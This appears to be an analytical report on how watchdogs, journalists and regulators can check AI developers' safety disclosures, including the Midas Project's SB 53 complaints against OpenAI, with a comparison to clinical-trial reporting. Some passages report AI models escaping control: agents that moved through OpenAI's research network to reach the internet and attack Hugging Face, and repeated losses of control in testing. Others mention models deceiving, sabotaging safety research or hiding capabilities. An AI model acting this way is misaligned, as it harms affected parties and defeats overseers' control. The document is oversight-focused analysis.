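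*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to, including for the danger of losing control of a model. A system card published on launch day can still have omissions like this, and comparing dates won't reveal them. A launch-day deadline also gives developers a reason to publish an incomplete card on time and add to it later. If the gaps between release and publication keep shrinking, researchers should check whether revisions in the first week are growing.

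## What watchdogs can establish from public records alone

In September 2026, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI's system cards lacked risk assessments the company had publicly promised, an omission anyone could confirm by reading the cards. Most outside checks of AI developers similarly compare public commitments with published documents. They are good at showing that a report is late or incomplete, but much less good at showing what happened inside the company before a launch.

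### Who keeps the records

The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, compares what AI companies have promised with what they publish at each release. It also runs Watchtower, a tool that logs changes to companies' policy pages. The group campaigns as well. When the Tech Oversight Project (2025) announced a critical report on OpenAI's restructuring plans, it quoted Johnston arguing that the public stood to lose something it was owed. The Midas Project's legal conclusions are therefore best read as one side's case, but readers can repeat its document comparisons themselves.

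Relying on insiders is riskier for a group like this. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed the Midas Project. The group said the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI referred Fortune to a post by Jason Kwon, by then its chief strategy officer, about Encode, another subpoenaed nonprofit. Kwon said that Encode's funding and its support for Musk's lawsuit raised "legitimate questions". Whoever was right, an employee who knows about a late sign-off may hesitate to tell a group whose contacts the company might demand.

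The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected public evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, including model cards and test results, and sent them a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

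None of the 37 indicators has a title about publishing safety reports on time. The closest are about testing by outsiders before deployment, reporting serious incidents, and the commitments made at Seoul. The experts weighed many things at once, so a reader can't tell from a grade whether a company's cards were late. The panel's recommendations are more helpful. On the order of events, the panel told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use "rather than after". It also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. An auditor looking for the sign-off on Gemini 3 Pro would have the same difficulty.

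Journalists can ask a company a question and publish the answer with a date. Google said in April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and that claim is now on record and can be checked against later documents. Individual researchers often write notes at the time, such as Stein-Perlman's remark that METR and Apollo tested GPT-4o when it was already in use.

These checks all depend on saved pages. For example, ConductAtlas has copies of OpenAI's page about its governance framework from 2 September 2026 at 00:05 UTC and 4 September at 00:06 UTC. Only the later copy lists an item called "Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra". That copy was saved at 5:06 p.m. on 3 September in California, so OpenAI was pointing readers to some kind of safety document on Astra by the end of launch day. This doesn't date Astra's system card, which may be a different document.

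A date usually needs a second source too. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces a lawsuit filed against OpenAI "today", and the page's metadata gives Sunday 15 November as the publication date. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the Attorney General filed the suit on Monday. Staff last changed the announcement on Monday morning, so they probably prepared it on Sunday. A one-day error is harmless here, but it could make a system card published on time look late.

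### GPT-5.3-Codex: punctual documents and a disputed review

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and published its system card the same day. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first launch the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) listed the safeguards OpenAI announced that day: safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement informed by threat intelligence.

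Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported on 10 February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of leaving out a different set of safeguards. The group reads the Preparedness Framework as also requiring protection against misbehavior by the model itself when it is rated High in cybersecurity, such as acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these protections in place before the release. If the group was right, OpenAI had broken SB 53 by departing from its own framework.

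OpenAI replied that it needed the extra protections only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. A spokesperson said the model had completed the company's "full testing and governance process".

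Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

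If the system card included the narrower reading on launch day, OpenAI didn't invent it to answer the Midas Project. OpenAI sometimes revises its cards, so a copy saved that day would confirm that the reading was there. But explaining a rule in a system card doesn't change the framework. SB 53 allows OpenAI to change it, and if the company had done so on 4 February, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about.

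OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous weakens its case, because the law requires companies to do little more than write a safety plan and follow it. Still, a court might accept a reasonable narrow reading of an ambiguous rule if the company published that reading before anyone objected.

The best evidence would be an internal record of who decided that the extra protections didn't apply, and when. A ruling from the Safety Advisory Group dated 3 February, with its reasons, would suggest that OpenAI had applied its rule as it understood it. If the earliest record were an email from 9 February, the decision would look like an excuse. Outsiders have seen no such record, so they can't tell whether the review was complete, even though the model and the card came out on the same day.

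The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing California's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Its known actions against OpenAI since then have concerned other events. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, announced in September, and a subpoena served around the start of October. The office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws, which could include SB 53.

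In November, the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the introduction is about attacks by experimental models. Unfair competition claims in California can rest on violations of other laws, so the title page doesn't rule out a claim based on SB 53. But in the public record, the GPT-5.3-Codex case still consists of an accusation and a denial.

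The Midas Project's September allegations are easier to check. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra include no such tiers, and that the Midas Project counts at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026.

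OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It had reported results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control. Watchdogs can establish from the cards that OpenAI didn't publish the tiers there, but not that it never assigned them. If it did assign them, it still has to explain why it left them out.

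### What medicine has that AI lacks

People who monitor clinical trials in the United States can use a public register to see which results are due by law. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires sponsors of many trials to report results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. A regulation clarifying which trials the law covers took effect in January 2017, so the first results under that regulation were due in January 2018.

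The next month, a team at the University of Oxford launched the FDAAA TrialsTracker. Its software downloads the register every working day, finds the trials the law covers, and lists those with overdue results. It also totals the fines the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have imposed.

Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, who worked on the tracker, measured compliance in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), published in the *Lancet*. Using register data from March 2018 to September 2019, they found 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had submitted results for 1,722 of these (40.9%) within the one-year limit and for another 964 late. The remaining 1,523, more than a third, had no results. The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. The odds of reporting on time were about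 three times as high for industry sponsors as for sponsors outside both industry and the US government, such as universities. Compliance hadn't improved since July 2018.

The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay, but at the time of the study it had never done so. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. Most sponsors reported late or not at all despite the deadline and the register, probably in part because nobody enforced the rule. But the register let outsiders count every late trial and publish a reliable percentage, which nobody can do for system cards.

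A missing report is easier to spot for a clinical trial than for an AI model, mainly because a trial normally gets its own number before its results exist. An AI model has no public entry before launch, so if the developer never publishes a card, someone has to notice. ClinicalTrials.gov also lists a completion date for each trial and keeps old versions of each record, which Holst and Carlisle used to find trials whose start dates had moved. SB 53 sets a deadline for AI developers' reports, but each company posts its report on its own website, and the law doesn't create a public list of models that need one.

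AI releases are easier to monitor than clinical trials in one way: the leading developers release few enough models that one person could keep an unofficial register in a spreadsheet, and people notice a major new model within hours. But a volunteer still couldn't fill in the date of the safety sign-off. The TrialsTracker has no equivalent measure either, since it tracks the time from a trial's completion to its results, which is closer to the publication gap than to the review gap.

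### How far public evidence goes

Watchdogs can most easily prove that a system card is missing or late, often with an archived page from launch day. They can also prove that two public statements contradict each other, if they saved both. It is harder to show that a company knew its statement was false.

Watchdogs can usually only suspect that a review was late. If a spokesperson answers questions about testing but not about approval, a journalist has a reason to ask when the review finished. If the company declines to answer, she can report that. She shouldn't treat the refusal as an admission that the review was late, because companies also decline to answer when the truth wouldn't hurt them.

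Outsiders see almost nothing of how a company uses a model internally. KQED reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. If they had stayed inside that network, the public would probably not have heard about the incident. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, far more than the handful outsiders could have listed.

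Skipped steps are also hard to see. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI explained in the system card why it thought the extra protections weren't required. Without that explanation, the Midas Project would have had less evidence. This gives companies a reason to waive steps silently, because doing so openly makes them easier to accuse. Backdating is even harder to detect, because outsiders rarely see the sign-off.

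Even a regulator with subpoena powers may not quickly learn much more than a watchdog can. In the complaint, the Attorney General says OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas mostly with public information and blog posts, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with the office, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

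### What companies object to

One reasonable objection developers have to strict deadlines is that a staged release has no single launch day. Google wanted to publish its fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro when the final version was ready, since the preview might still change. But the first users of a preview also need to know its risks. A company can publish a short, dated card at the first stage and an addendum when the model or its audience changes. OpenAI already adds to its cards, which makes this fairly easy.

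Another objection, which OpenAI raised about GPT-4.1, is that minor models don't need a report. This has some merit, because full cards for every small update would be repetitive and few people would read them. A paragraph would be enough in such cases. The company could name the earlier model whose tests it relied on, explain why those tests still apply, and say who decided that. Outsiders could then tell whether the company omitted the card deliberately or forgot it.

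The objection about sensitive content is the strongest, since details of a test for biological weapons could help someone build one. McCaslin and colleagues accept this. They recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. This takes time, and readers have to trust the third party. But the objection doesn't justify withholding dates, because knowing that a committee met on 27 February doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

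### Disclosures that would narrow the gap

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, includes a question about how long staff had to interpret test results before deployment. A developer could answer it in one sentence without new testing, so the main drawback would be embarrassment if the time was short, such as two days. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for chemical and biological tests but think it would be relatively easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

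A company could comply and still hide a good deal. It might report that a team had ten days, even though the most important result arrived on the ninth. STREAM also asks about notable disagreements over the results. Disclosing these would help more in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, because readers would know whether anyone at OpenAI had doubted that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It would also have greater drawbacks, because staff may be less frank if they expect their objections to become public, and the company decides which disagreements are notable.

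*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for AI tests that covers their design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. If the record dated each stage, readers could see whether a test required for release ended before the launch and how long the company took to publish the result.

Evaluation Cards relies mostly on software that collects existing public information on 5,816 models. This leaves developers with little to do, but the software can't recover a date that a company never published. Reuel and colleagues leave some steps, such as commitments made before a test, to separate systems like preregistration, because asking for information with no public trace might discourage people from using the cards. Developers would therefore have to supply many of the dates. Most should already be in their test logs, but someone would need to collect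 and check them for dozens of tests.

The record so far suggests that few developers would volunteer a timeline of their tests. Reuel and colleagues compared cases in which a developer and an outside party had reported results for the same model and test. The outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce a result, and the developers had filled in 0.0%. Even a timeline that looked complete could omit an embarrassing test, and it might not cover the decision to release the model.

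The most useful disclosure about that decision would be a line in the system card identifying the snapshot, the person or committee that approved it, and the date and time of approval. If the company also published a hash of the sign-off, an auditor, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, could later check that the file hadn't changed. This would be almost no burden if the review finished on time. The company could still give a false date, but it might then face a penalty under SB 53. The line wouldn't show which steps the company had waived or how much of the evidence the approvers had read.
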